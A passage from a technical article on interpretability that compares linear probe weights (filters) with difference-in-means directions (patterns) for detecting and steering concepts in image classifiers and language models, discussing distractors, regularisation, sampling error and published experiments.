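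This test was favourable to patterns because the data followed the linear model exactly, the distractor was independent of the label, and there were about 16 measurements per channel. Haufe and colleagues also analysed a real recording of brain waves from a person sitting with closed eyes. A small source inside the head should produce a smooth pattern on the scalp, so they checked how well a single source could reproduce each pattern and filter. For five rhythms, the best-fitting source had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 with the pattern but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the filter. We have no comparable physical law for predicting what a concept direction in a neural network should look like.

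### What a penalty on the weights does

The simulation suggests that an L2 penalty moves filters toward the concept direction. For least-squares regression with penalty strength λ, the filter is proportional to

(Σ_x + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

The penalty adds λ to the variance in every direction, just as isotropic noise would. When λ is far larger than any variance in Σ_x, the matrix is nearly λI and its inverse only rescales the vector. The filter then points along the difference in means. In the Gaussian example, the formula gives:

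| Penalty λ | Filter | Angle to the concept direction | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 63° | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.89 |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | 15° | 0.85 |
| 10 | (1, 0.03) | 2° | 0.83 |

Here, λ = 0 gives the best accuracy but the worst estimate of the concept's direction. A penalty improves accuracy only when there are too few examples to estimate the covariance well. The best value for prediction therefore depends on the amount of data and the noise, and it may be too small to turn the filter into a pattern.

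In Mehrafarin and Konstas, the probes' filters and patterns remained far apart even after cross-validation selected each probe's L2 penalty from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000. Cross-validation scored each value by how often the probe ranked a positive example above a negative one. The median cosine similarity between filter and pattern was still only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which correspond to angles of 73 and 77 degrees.

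Accuracy may hardly constrain the penalty. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for hallucination, the same kind of ranking score changed by at most 0.8% as the penalty setting varied by a factor of 10,000. This shows that detection is robust. The paper takes it as a sign that the direction is robust, but filters pointing in quite different directions can detect a concept almost equally well, so the angles between the filters would be better evidence about the direction.

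This matters because some methods use the filter itself as the concept direction. *RAPTOR* (2026) chooses a penalty by validation for each model, layer and concept, then steers with the normalized weights. Before fitting, it divides each activation entry by its standard deviation, and afterwards it divides the corresponding weight by the same number. As a result, even an extremely strong penalty produces the difference in means with each entry divided by its variance, rather than the difference in means itself. If a concept raises two entries equally but the second has ten times the variance of the first, the resulting filter is proportional to (10, 1) instead of (1, 1), an error of 39 degrees.

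Researchers can also choose the penalty by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) did this for a probe of people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. The penalty that worked best for interventions also brought the probe closest to a direction learned directly from interventions. Unlike choosing the penalty by detection alone, this method requires a behaviour to measure.

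Another problem with L1 penalties is that the sparse filters they produce don't show how many entries the concept occupies. Haufe and colleagues point out that a filter can be sparse even when the concept it reads is spread over many channels, or dense even when the concept is confined to one. A researcher who believes that the concept direction is sparse should therefore put the penalty on the pattern, not the filter.

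### When concepts occur together

The difference in means is exact only if everything else in the activation is uncorrelated with the label. Suppose the concept under study has the direction (1, 0) and a second concept has the direction (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. If the second concept occurs in 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones, the difference in means is

(1, 0.8 − 0.2) = (1, 0.6)

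This estimate is 31 degrees off, and more data of the same kind won't help. If there's no noise, a least-squares filter trained on the same examples is exactly (1, 0), because the first entry predicts the label perfectly and the second adds no information.

So a filter can be closer to the concept direction than a pattern, but it moves away when there is noise or when the two concepts' directions aren't perpendicular. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 in both entries, the second concept becomes useful for predicting the first, and the filter moves to 20 degrees from the concept direction. If the second concept instead lay along (1, 1), the noise-free filter would be (1, −1), 45 degrees off, while the difference in means would be (1.6, 0.6), 21 degrees off.

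Whether it's a mistake to include the second concept in the direction depends on why the two concepts are correlated. The concepts may occur together because of how the network works or because of how the examples were collected, and Haufe and colleagues note that data analysis can't distinguish these cases. They still prefer patterns, because a pattern will at worst include channels related to a correlated process, whereas a filter can also give large weights to channels unrelated to any process of interest.

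If the second concept has labels, one simple correction is to compute the difference in means separately for examples with and without that concept, then average the two differences. In the example above, both differences are (1, 0). Another is to regress the activations on both labels together, which is the labelled version of the theorem's general form. Neither works for a correlated concept that nobody has thought to label, and Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concept directions to future research.

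### When examples are few

Isotropic noise doesn't change the optimal filter's direction or bias the difference in means, but it can still make an estimate from a finite sample very inaccurate. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in each, and the true difference in means has length 9. With 100 examples per class, each class mean has an error of variance 1/100 in every dimension, so their difference has an error of variance 2/100. Over 4,096 dimensions, the expected squared length of the error is 81.9, slightly more than the squared length of the true difference, 81.

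Almost all of this error is perpendicular to the true difference, because only one of the 4,096 dimensions lies along it. The expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the concept direction is therefore about

9 / √(81 + 81.9) ≈ 0.7

which is an angle of 45 degrees. That's far better than a random guess, whose cosine similarity would typically be within 0.03 of zero, but it's as large an error as the heartbeat causes in the two-channel filter.

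The classes are still more than six standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, so a classifier that used it would misclassify fewer than one in a thousand new examples. Measuring the classifier's accuracy therefore wouldn't reveal the problem.

In general, if L is the length of the true difference, V is the noise variance summed over all dimensions and n is the number of examples per class, the cosine similarity is about

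L / √(L² + 2V/n)

One very noisy direction can therefore add as much error to the estimate as thousands of ordinary ones. If the example had one extra dimension with a standard deviation of 100, like the massive activations in some language models, the cosine similarity would typically drop to about 0.47. Haufe and colleagues describe the same risk in brain recordings, where a large artifact with a tiny correlation with the label can dominate the covariance. Using correlations instead would suppress the artifact but introduce the distortion seen in the simulation.

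Training a classifier doesn't avoid sampling error. With only 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, some linear classifier can almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that logistic regression on such data converges toward the direction with the widest gap between the classes. In this example, that direction would be close to the estimated difference in means, including its sampling error, because random noise vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Converting the filter back to a pattern doesn't remove this error either. If the filter's readout reproduces the training labels, its pattern on those data is the same difference in means.

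*Pretty Linear Liars* gives an idea of how much of an estimate might be noise in practice. It measured the covariance of the birth-year label with each of 4,096 principal components of the activations, and 3,976 of these covariances were within three standard errors of zero. Many of those components could have weak but real covariances with the label, but this sample can't distinguish them from chance.

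A simple check is to estimate the direction twice from separate examples. If the errors are independent, the cosine similarity between the two estimates is about the square of each one's similarity to the truth. In the example above, it would be about 0.5. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared versions of each probe trained on different training sets and took the least similar pair. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.99 for patterns and for differences in means, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for filters in the two models. Any two training sets shared three of their four parts, so these numbers overstate the stability of all three kinds of direction, but the gap between filters and the other two is still informative. Repeating the estimate also can't reveal bias from a correlated concept, because every sample would have the same bias.

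Prior knowledge can reduce sampling error. In the 64-channel simulation, adding an L1 penalty to the patterns made them slightly worse with 1,000 measurements, but Haufe and colleagues report that it improved them with fewer.

### Which direction to use

A filter is the right tool for detecting whether a concept is present. Finding out how activations change with the concept, changing the concept's strength, and testing whether a later part of the network depends on it all require a pattern. If the concept's strength rises by 1, the activation moves by the pattern a, so a later linear readout with weights v changes by v·a, whatever the filter is.

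In the Gaussian example, projecting out the concept direction (1, 0) removes all information about the class, because only channel 2 remains and it contains none. Projecting out the filter (1, 2) instead leaves a difference between the classes along (0.8, −0.4), which another classifier can read. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting a multiple of one fixed direction from each activation can remove all linearly readable information about a concept only if that direction is the pattern.

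They also place filters and patterns on a single scale. For a direction v of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between the readout v·x and the label, and let V be the readout's variance. The directions on the scale maximize

R²·V^γ

At γ = 0, only prediction counts, and the result is the least-squares filter. As γ grows without limit, only variance counts, and the result is the first principal component. At γ = 1, the result is the difference in means, because R²·V equals the squared covariance of the readout with the label, divided by the label's variance. That covariance is proportional to the dot product of v and m₁ − m₀, which is largest when the two point the same way.

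Fel and colleagues tested this scale on Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which the type of background always matched the type of bird in the training data. They trained classifiers on fixed activations, penalized them for relying on the background along a chosen direction, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. With the least-squares filter as the direction, accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, stayed roughly level between 1 and 2, and fell as the direction approached the principal component. The nonlinear classifier did best near γ = 1.5, where it was only about 1.5 points more accurate than with the difference in means. For this purpose, avoiding the filter matters more than finding the exact pattern.

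Each row of an SAE's encoder acts as a filter and each column of its decoder acts as a pattern, so Fel and colleagues recommend using encoder rows for detection and decoder columns for interventions.

The choice of examples matters as much as the choice of formula. If a second concept is equally common in examples with and without the first, it doesn't contribute to the expected difference in means. Balancing the dataset this way would correct the whole 31-degree error in the example with 80% and 20%. It doesn't correct for unbalanced concepts or reduce the sampling error from isotropic noise.

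Paired examples can help with both. A pair might be the same image with and without an added timestamp, or two prompts that differ only in the concept. The average difference within pairs is still the difference in means, but anything the two members share cancels out, even if nobody has labelled it. If each pair shared 90% of its noise variance in the 4,096-dimensional example, 100 pairs would raise the expected cosine similarity from 0.7 to 0.95, the same improvement as using ten times as many unpaired examples. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also builds concept directions from pairs of prompts, but normalizes each difference before summing, so a few large differences can't dominate the result.

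If the edit that creates a pair changes more than the concept, the estimated direction includes those other changes too. For example, translating an English sentence into French also changes its length and its rare words.

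## Do trained image networks contain distractors?

Most of the distractors described so far come from examples designed to contain them. A trained network might not have any that matter. If each of its filters lay along a principal component of the activations, every filter would match its pattern and no correction would be necessary. Researchers have checked this in image classifiers, using single neurons, labelled concepts and unlabelled concepts.

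Kindermans and colleagues had a general reason to expect distractors. As an image passes through a classifier's layers, the activations become less sensitive to changes that don't affect the answer. Cancelling a distractor is one way to achieve this.

### A test for single neurons

A neuron multiplies the activation x of the previous layer by a weight vector w and usually replaces negative results with zero. Kindermans and colleagues used the neuron's output before that last step, y = w·x, as the concept. The weights are then a filter that computes y exactly, and the pattern is the direction in which the inputs move when y rises. This choice needs no labels, but it makes a distractor whatever varies independently of one neuron's output. That output needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

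To compare candidate directions, they defined a quality measure. An estimator S takes an input x and returns a guess at its signal, S(x). If the guess is right, nothing in the remainder x − S(x) should predict the neuron's output. The measure is

ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

where v ranges over all linear readouts of the remainder. It equals 1 if no readout of the remainder is correlated with y, and 0 if some readout predicts y perfectly.

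The filter estimator assumes that the signal lies along the weights, so S(x) = yw/‖w‖². The pattern estimator is S(x) = ya, where a = Cov(x, y)/Var(y). In the two-input toy model, when the concept and the distractor both have variance 1, the filter estimator scores 0.55 and the pattern estimator 1.

Kindermans and colleagues also split the pattern in two, one for positive outputs and one for negative outputs. A neuron that replaces negative results with zero has to cancel distractors only when its output is positive, so the distractors may differ between the two cases. The pattern for positive outputs is

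a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y])

where E₊ averages only over inputs that give a positive output.

They applied the measure to VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three dense layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, while each neuron in a dense layer takes input from the whole previous layer. They fitted the patterns on half of the ImageNet training photographs, fitted v on the other half and computed ρ on 50,000 further images. Random directions removed almost none of the correlation. The filters removed somewhat more in the first layer, where they resemble the patterns, but were hardly better than random directions in higher layers. The patterns removed much more. Single and split patterns performed similarly in all but one convolutional layer. In the dense layers, the single pattern left considerable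 correlation and the split pattern removed the most.

The patterns' high scores aren't surprising, because the formula for a is the one that makes the covariance between y and the remainder zero. The filters' low scores are more informative, and sampling error is an unlikely explanation with hundreds of thousands of images. But even an untrained filter can score badly. For the filter estimator, ρ depends only on the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ_x, and on u, the weight vector scaled to length 1:

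ρ = 1 − √(1 − 1/[(uᵀΣ_xu)(uᵀΣ_x⁻¹u)])

Here uᵀΣ_xu is the variance of the readout along u, and 1/(uᵀΣ_x⁻¹u) is the part of that variance that readouts perpendicular to u can't predict. The two are equal if u is an eigenvector of Σ_x, and then ρ = 1. If half of the inputs' principal components have variance 10 and the other half have variance 1, a random weight vector in a high-dimensional space would score only about 0.18.

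Low scores therefore show that a layer's inputs are correlated and that the weights don't follow the principal components. These two conditions are enough for distractors to exist relative to a neuron's output. To show that training turned the weights to cancel the distractors, we'd need to compare trained weights with random ones on the same inputs.

### Explaining a whole decision

Kindermans and colleagues combined the neurons' patterns layer by layer to explain a decision of the whole network. The usual way to trace an output back to the pixels is to compute its gradient, multiplying by each layer's weights in reverse order. Their method PatternNet multiplies by the patterns a₊ instead and produces an image of the estimated signal. A second method, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern and produces a heat map of how much each pixel contributed.

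In the toy model, multiplying the weights (1, −1) by the pattern (1, 0) entry by entry gives (1, 0), so the channel that contains only the distractor gets no credit. Multiplying the weights by the input instead gives (y + ε, −ε), where ε is the distractor's strength. The distractor cancels when the network adds the two entries, but a heat map shows them separately, so it looks noisy.

To test the heat maps, they divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their heat-map values, and replaced the top 100 one at a time, each with its own average colour. These patches cover about 16% of the image. The better the heat map, the faster the network should lose confidence in its original answer. Confidence fell fastest by far with split patterns. Single patterns did worse than filters and beat only a random order, although they had matched split patterns in nearly every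 convolutional layer. A direction can therefore capture the signal of individual neurons well but explain the whole network poorly.

Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) repeated this test in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* and included eight other published methods. PatternAttribution corrects for distractors but performed only about as well as Guided Backpropagation, which uses the ordinary weights and drops negative values during the backward pass. They also found that PatternAttribution gives no credit to an input when the network's output has levelled off, because the gradient there is zero.

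Integrated Gradients, one of the eight other methods, avoids this problem by averaging gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. When Schwarzenberg and Castle put the patterns into this method, it went from one of the weaker methods to the best. This is better evidence for patterns, since the two versions differ only in whether the backward pass uses them. But the test is disputed, partly because a network may behave unreliably on images full of flat patches.

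Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) raised a more basic objection in *When Explanations Lie*. They replaced the weights of VGG16's last layer with random numbers, which changes the network's predictions. In their example, the PatternAttribution map only changed sign. A map can't explain why the network predicted a class if, apart from its sign, it doesn't depend on the layer that determines the prediction.

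They traced the problem to the pattern formula. Multiplying a filter by Σ_x is one step of power iteration, a standard method for finding the direction of largest variance. Each step turns vectors toward that direction. For example, the filters (0.1, 1) and (0.2, −1) are 163 degrees apart. If the inputs have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, their patterns are proportional to (10, 1) and (20, −1), which are 9 degrees apart.

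The effect repeats as the backward pass goes through many layers. When Sixt and colleagues started the pass from pairs of random vectors, the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 by the first layers. They explained this mathematically for PatternNet, and conceded that converging on one direction may even be desirable if it is the signal's direction. For PatternAttribution, they relied on measurements from a single set of patterns.

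Although this criticism is about explanations, it supports the claim that activations are correlated, since patterns collapse in this way only if the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. But a direction shared by most neurons' patterns covaries with most neurons' outputs, so it isn't a distractor for those neurons. Because so many outputs rise and fall together, a single neuron's output is a poor substitute for a concept. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets maps of this kind more favourably, as showing which input information the network used rather than how much each input mattered.

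Patterns do better in tests with a known answer. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* adapts Haufe and colleagues' 64-channel simulation to small images whose upper right corner contained only the distractor and background noise. Many popular methods gave that corner substantial importance even when the classifier was almost perfectly accurate. PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored almost perfectly at ranking signal pixels above the rest. The score for LIME, a widely used method, levelled off at about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

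However, their maps for individual images barely resembled those images and closely matched the average map for the whole dataset. The classifiers were also linear, and the researchers had added the distractor to the data. The study shows which methods handle distractors, but not whether trained networks contain them. The same is true of the proof by Wilming and colleagues that the pattern gives a suppressor exactly zero importance when there are two inputs.

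### Concepts with labels

Pahde and colleagues studied concepts that they could add to an image or remove from it. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a dataset of 25,331 skin lesion images. In a dataset of hand X-rays for predicting bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. They also used FunnyBirds, which generates pictures of birds, to create 10 classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape. All other parts were random, so a classifier had to rely on the defining part. For each dataset, they trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 image classifiers.

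They then fitted concept activation vectors (CAVs), directions that separate activations with a concept from activations without it. A filter CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier, such as an SVM, and a pattern CAV is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. To get the true concept direction, they subtracted the activation of an image without the concept from the activation of the same image with it. In every convolutional layer of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern CAV had a higher average cosine similarity with these differences than the SVM's filter CAV did. The filter CAV, however, was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

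The design of this test made it nearly certain that the pattern CAV would beat the other estimators. The target is the average of the paired differences, which is itself a difference in means, so the pattern CAV is almost the same calculation on different images. The scoring also favours it, because the single vector with the highest possible average similarity to the paired differences is their sum after each is scaled to length 1. That sum will usually point in nearly the same direction as their mean.

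The target is still the right one, because the concept direction is defined as the change in activations when only the concept changes. The experiment shows that classifiers fitted to a trained network's activations point away from the concept direction, but it doesn't show why. Distractors could be the reason, but so could differences in scale between activation entries, since filter CAVs came closer to the target when Pahde and colleagues rescaled the entries first. A shortage of examples might also contribute. Fewer than 253 of the ISIC2019 images had the timestamp, and Pahde and colleagues note that filter CAVs are sensitive to the random seed when data is scarce.

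Applications such as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) give a less circular test. TCAV measures whether a classifier's prediction depends on a concept. For each image with the concept, it computes the dot product of the CAV and the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation. A positive result means a small step along the CAV would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive result, so 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

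Because the bird classifiers had to use the class-defining part, their scores should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the average distance from 0.5 reached its maximum, also 0.5, with pattern CAVs but not with filter CAVs. All CAVs reached the maximum in ResNet18, where the sensitivity to a concept spread over the whole image, which made noise in irrelevant areas less harmful.

This distance ignores the sign, so a CAV that always pointed in the opposite direction would also get a perfect score. The sensitivity maps suggest that this didn't happen with the pattern CAVs, which showed positive sensitivity on the correct part. In VGG16, noise in the filter CAV's maps for one wing concept outweighed the sensitivity on the wing itself and made the total effect negative.

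### Removing a shortcut

The timestamp appeared only on melanoma images, so the classifiers learned to use it as a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by training each network further with a penalty on the squared dot product of its gradient and the CAV. If the CAV points along the concept direction, the penalty makes the output insensitive to the timestamp. They measured accuracy on clean images and on images that all had a timestamp. They also used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a prediction among the pixels, to compute the share of relevance on the timestamp.

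| Network | CAV used for the correction | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, timestamp on every image | Relevance on the timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | No correction | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| VGG16 | Four filter CAVs | 0.81–0.82 | 0.30–0.37 | 0.54–0.60 |
| VGG16 | Pattern CAV | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| ResNet18 | No correction | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| ResNet18 | Four filter CAVs | 0.82–0.84 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.29 |
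| ResNet18 | Pattern CAV | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | No correction | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Four filter CAVs | 0.86–0.87 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Pattern CAV | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The difference in VGG16 is large, and all five corrections there used the same penalty weight, so the CAVs' directions must explain most of the gap unless their lengths were very different. But the pattern CAV wasn't best on every measure. Pahde and colleagues also computed how far VGG16's TCAV score for the timestamp was from 0.5 after correction, using the true differences as the concept direction. The distance fell from 0.14 to 0.10 with the pattern CAV and to 0.07 with the CAV from logistic regression, although the standard errors were 0.02, so the difference between the two CAVs could be chance.

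In ResNet18, relevance on the timestamp barely changed, yet accuracy on stamped images rose by 19 percentage points. The relevance measure may be unreliable here. Sixt and colleagues found that many versions of LRP ignore a network's later layers. A mixed version partly avoids this problem in VGG16 but not in ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as ResNet18.

ResNet18's 8-point loss of accuracy on clean images is harder to dismiss. If the examples without a timestamp came from all classes, the difference in means would also contain the typical look of melanoma, and the penalty would suppress useful information as well as the shortcut. Pahde and colleagues suspect a similar correlation in the X-ray experiment, where the pattern CAV did worse than three of the four filter CAVs in ResNet18. Its accuracy on brightened images was 0.67, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression, 0.73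 for the SVM and 0.69 for lasso (regression with an L1 penalty). In VGG16 the pattern CAV was again best, with 0.75 against 0.55 to 0.70 for the filters, and it did not reduce accuracy on normal images.

Artificial timestamps are an easy case, so Pahde and colleagues also tried to remove artifacts already in the skin images. The relevance of band-aids in VGG16 fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with the pattern CAV and to between 0.43 and 0.50 with the filters. In ResNet18 it stayed at 0.26 with every method, but band-aids already had little effect on that network's accuracy.

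These results suggest that the difference between filters and patterns matters in practice, at least in VGG16. They don't show that distractors are the cause, because a filter that was wrong for lack of data would also fail to remove a shortcut. Fitting the CAVs on more examples would help separate the two explanations, since only the error from scarce data should shrink.

### Concepts nobody has labelled

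Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn filters and patterns for hundreds of concepts at once, without labels. They call a concept's filter its decoding direction because it reads the concept from an activation. They call the pattern its encoding direction because the network writes the concept along it. They work with the activations at individual positions in a network's last convolutional layer, where each position corresponds to a patch of the image.

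Each filter and its threshold form a detector that sorts patches by whether they contain a concept. Training pushes the detectors to assign each patch to only a few concepts. One version of the method also pushes each filter to be perpendicular to the other concepts' patterns, so that it responds only to its own concept's pattern.

Another part of the training shifts an image's activations until every detector's output is balanced between yes and no, then rewards detectors for which the classifier's prediction of the image's class is also as uncertain as possible. The idea is that if the detectors have found the concepts the classifier relies on, removing the evidence for all of them should leave the classifier with no basis for choosing a class.

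The usual covariance formula for the pattern doesn't work well here, because many concepts exclude each other. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the strengths of the two concepts are negatively correlated. Doumanoglou and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which each patch has one of three concepts. A concept's strength is between 2.75 and 5 when it is present and between 0 and 2.25 when it is absent. For these numbers, the covariance formula gives

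s₁ − 0.4s₂ − 0.4s₃

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the true concept directions. If these were perpendicular, the estimate would be about 30 degrees off.

Their solution is to compute the covariance using only patches in which the concept is present. In patches that contain a car, the strength of the car concept still varies, but switching between car and tree no longer links the strengths of the two concepts. This assumes that the strengths otherwise vary independently, which is exactly true in the synthetic data.

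In that test, the activations had eight dimensions and included two distractors. When Doumanoglou and colleagues supplied the true strengths, the patterns from selected patches matched the concept directions perfectly, while those from all patches were less reliable. The full method, which had to find the concepts itself, also recovered all three directions. Its filters were perpendicular to both distractors, although the training did not require this. Removing the requirement that filters be perpendicular to other concepts' patterns raised the typical error in the strengths from 0.06 to 0.31 and made the patterns less accurate.

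They then applied the method to five trained classifiers. In ResNet18, 407 of 512 detectors matched a labelled concept, and they covered 269 different concepts. The standard for a match was low, however, because the detected and labelled areas had to overlap by only 4% of their combined area. About 81% of the detections were correct, but the detectors found only about 20% of a concept's occurrences. For detectors trained with labels for the same concepts, 84% of detections were correct, and they found 60% of occurrences.

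The concept directions in real networks are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues devised a substitute called the "dreaming direction". They took an image containing the concept, repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the detector's readout, and fitted a line to the resulting movement of the activation. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the patterns had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this direction, an angle of less than about 46 degrees. Random directions in these spaces would typically have similarities within about 0.04 of zero.

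This agreement is less independent than it seems. Let J be the matrix that gives the response of each activation entry to each pixel. The small pixel change that raises w·x fastest moves the activation along JJᵀw. The covariance formula gives the direction Σ_x w, and Σ_x would be proportional to JJᵀ if the pixels were isotropic noise and the network responded linearly. The dreaming direction is therefore a kind of pattern. For detecting distractors, its distance from the filter matters more than its closeness to the pattern.

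Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their patterns with pattern CAVs fitted to labelled examples of the same concepts in ResNet18. In 34% of concept-class pairs, the network's predictions were more sensitive to the pattern CAV than to any of their own patterns with the same label. They conclude that pattern CAVs have less influence on the network, since 34% is below 50%. This comparison overstates the difference, because 50% is the chance level only for concepts with a single learned pattern. With two learned patterns, an equally influential pattern CAV would come first only a third of the time. The 407 matched detectors shared 269 labels, so the chance level is somewhere between 40% and 50%, and ties, which counted against the pattern CAV, would lower it further.

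Their most informative comparison for distractors is between patterns from selected patches and patterns from all patches. They used a version of the method in which the patterns don't affect how the filters are trained, so only the choice of patches differed. The patterns from all patches were clearly further from the dreaming directions. Other concepts in real images therefore do disturb the estimate, and a better formula applied to the same data wouldn't fix this. But these concepts disturb the pattern because they are correlated with the concept under study, so they aren't distractors in the strict sense.

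## Do distractors mislead probes and steering vectors in language models?

In trained image classifiers, filters pointed away from the concept direction, but the experiments didn't establish how much of the gap came from distractors. Language-model researchers detect a concept by projecting activations onto a direction, and they steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. Filters suit detection, but some researchers also steer with them. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains logistic regressions to tell pairs of emotions apart in LLaMA-3-70B, scales their weight vectors to length 1 and uses them as steering vectors.

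### Adding a filter instead of the concept direction

The two-input model of Kindermans and colleagues shows what can go wrong. Adding the concept direction, (1, 0), to an activation raises the concept by 1 and leaves the distractor alone. The filter mixes the concept direction with the distractor's direction, (1, 1):

(1, −1) = 2·(1, 0) − 1·(1, 1)

Adding the vector therefore raises the concept by 2 and lowers the distractor by 1. If the concept is French and the distractor is legal language, the text becomes more French but uses less legal language. Adding a smaller multiple of the vector doesn't fix this, because it shrinks both changes by the same factor.

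In this model, a push of length 1 along the filter raises the concept by 1.41, while an equally long push along the concept direction raises it by 1. But a push affects behaviour only through later layers, which may not read the concept with the best filter. A later readout with weights (1, 0) would respond only 0.71 times as strongly to a push along the filter as to an equally long push along the concept direction. A readout with weights (1, 2) rises with the concept, but adding the filter would lower the readout.

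### Changing what a model treats as true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued that when logistic regression is used to probe for truthfulness, the direction it finds is tilted away from the truth direction to reduce interference from other features. This is the distractor effect under another name. Their alternative, "mass-mean probing", takes the difference in means as the truth direction and applies the inverse covariance matrix only when classifying data of the same kind as the training data.

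They compared the two directions by having LLaMA-2 models label statements about Spanish words as true or false. At the end of each statement, they added a direction to the activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. An effect of 0 means the intervention changed nothing. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. They fitted every direction on other kinds of text. Each cell below gives the effect for logistic regression, then for the difference in means.

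| Text used to fit the direction | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| The same, plus negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
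| The same, plus "x is smaller than y" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

The difference in means had the larger effect in all ten comparisons in the 13-billion-parameter model, usually by a wide margin. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it had the larger effect in seven of ten, and most of the gaps were small. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict these differences in effect.

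Part of the gap may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to the probe's own readout, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For the difference in means, δ, this gives δ itself. For a filter w, it gives the multiple of w that satisfies w·(cw) = w·δ, and the length of that vector is

‖δ‖ × (cosine between w and δ)

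If the filter were 73 degrees from the difference in means, the push along the filter would be less than a third as long as the push along the difference in means. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effect of a worse direction from the effect of a weaker push.

The bottom row of the table is also a reason to doubt that the directions represent truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted the directions in that row on text with no true or false statements, in which the last token was either the model's most likely continuation or its hundredth most likely. In the smaller model, the resulting difference-in-means direction changed the labels about as much as some of the truth directions did. They suggest that this happened because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. So a direction can steer well without representing the intended concept.

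### Equal detection, unequal steering

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, extended the comparison to 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The difference in means and a linear probe both averaged about 0.94. It scores steering from 0 to 2 by combining a language model's grades for whether the output contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The difference in means scored 0.239, SAE latents 0.165 and the linear probe 0.098.

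All three scores are low, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better. The ranking of SAEs is also disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench's ratings with concepts from Stack Exchange forums and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

For distractors, the contrast between the probe and the difference in means is more useful. The two directions detected concepts equally well, but one steered more than twice as well as the other, so AUROC alone doesn't determine which direction a probe has found. Similarly, when Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features, they place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale and require an intervention for the strongest claims.

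AxBench didn't measure or vary distractors, so it doesn't show that they caused the gap. Isotropic noise and a shortage of examples would explain the gap poorly, because they would leave the probe close to the difference in means, with much the same sampling error. Correlated variation in the activations would move the probe away from the difference in means, but so might details of its training. If the probe had learned to cancel strong distractors, we'd expect it to detect concepts better than the difference in means, but it didn't.

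### Erasing a concept

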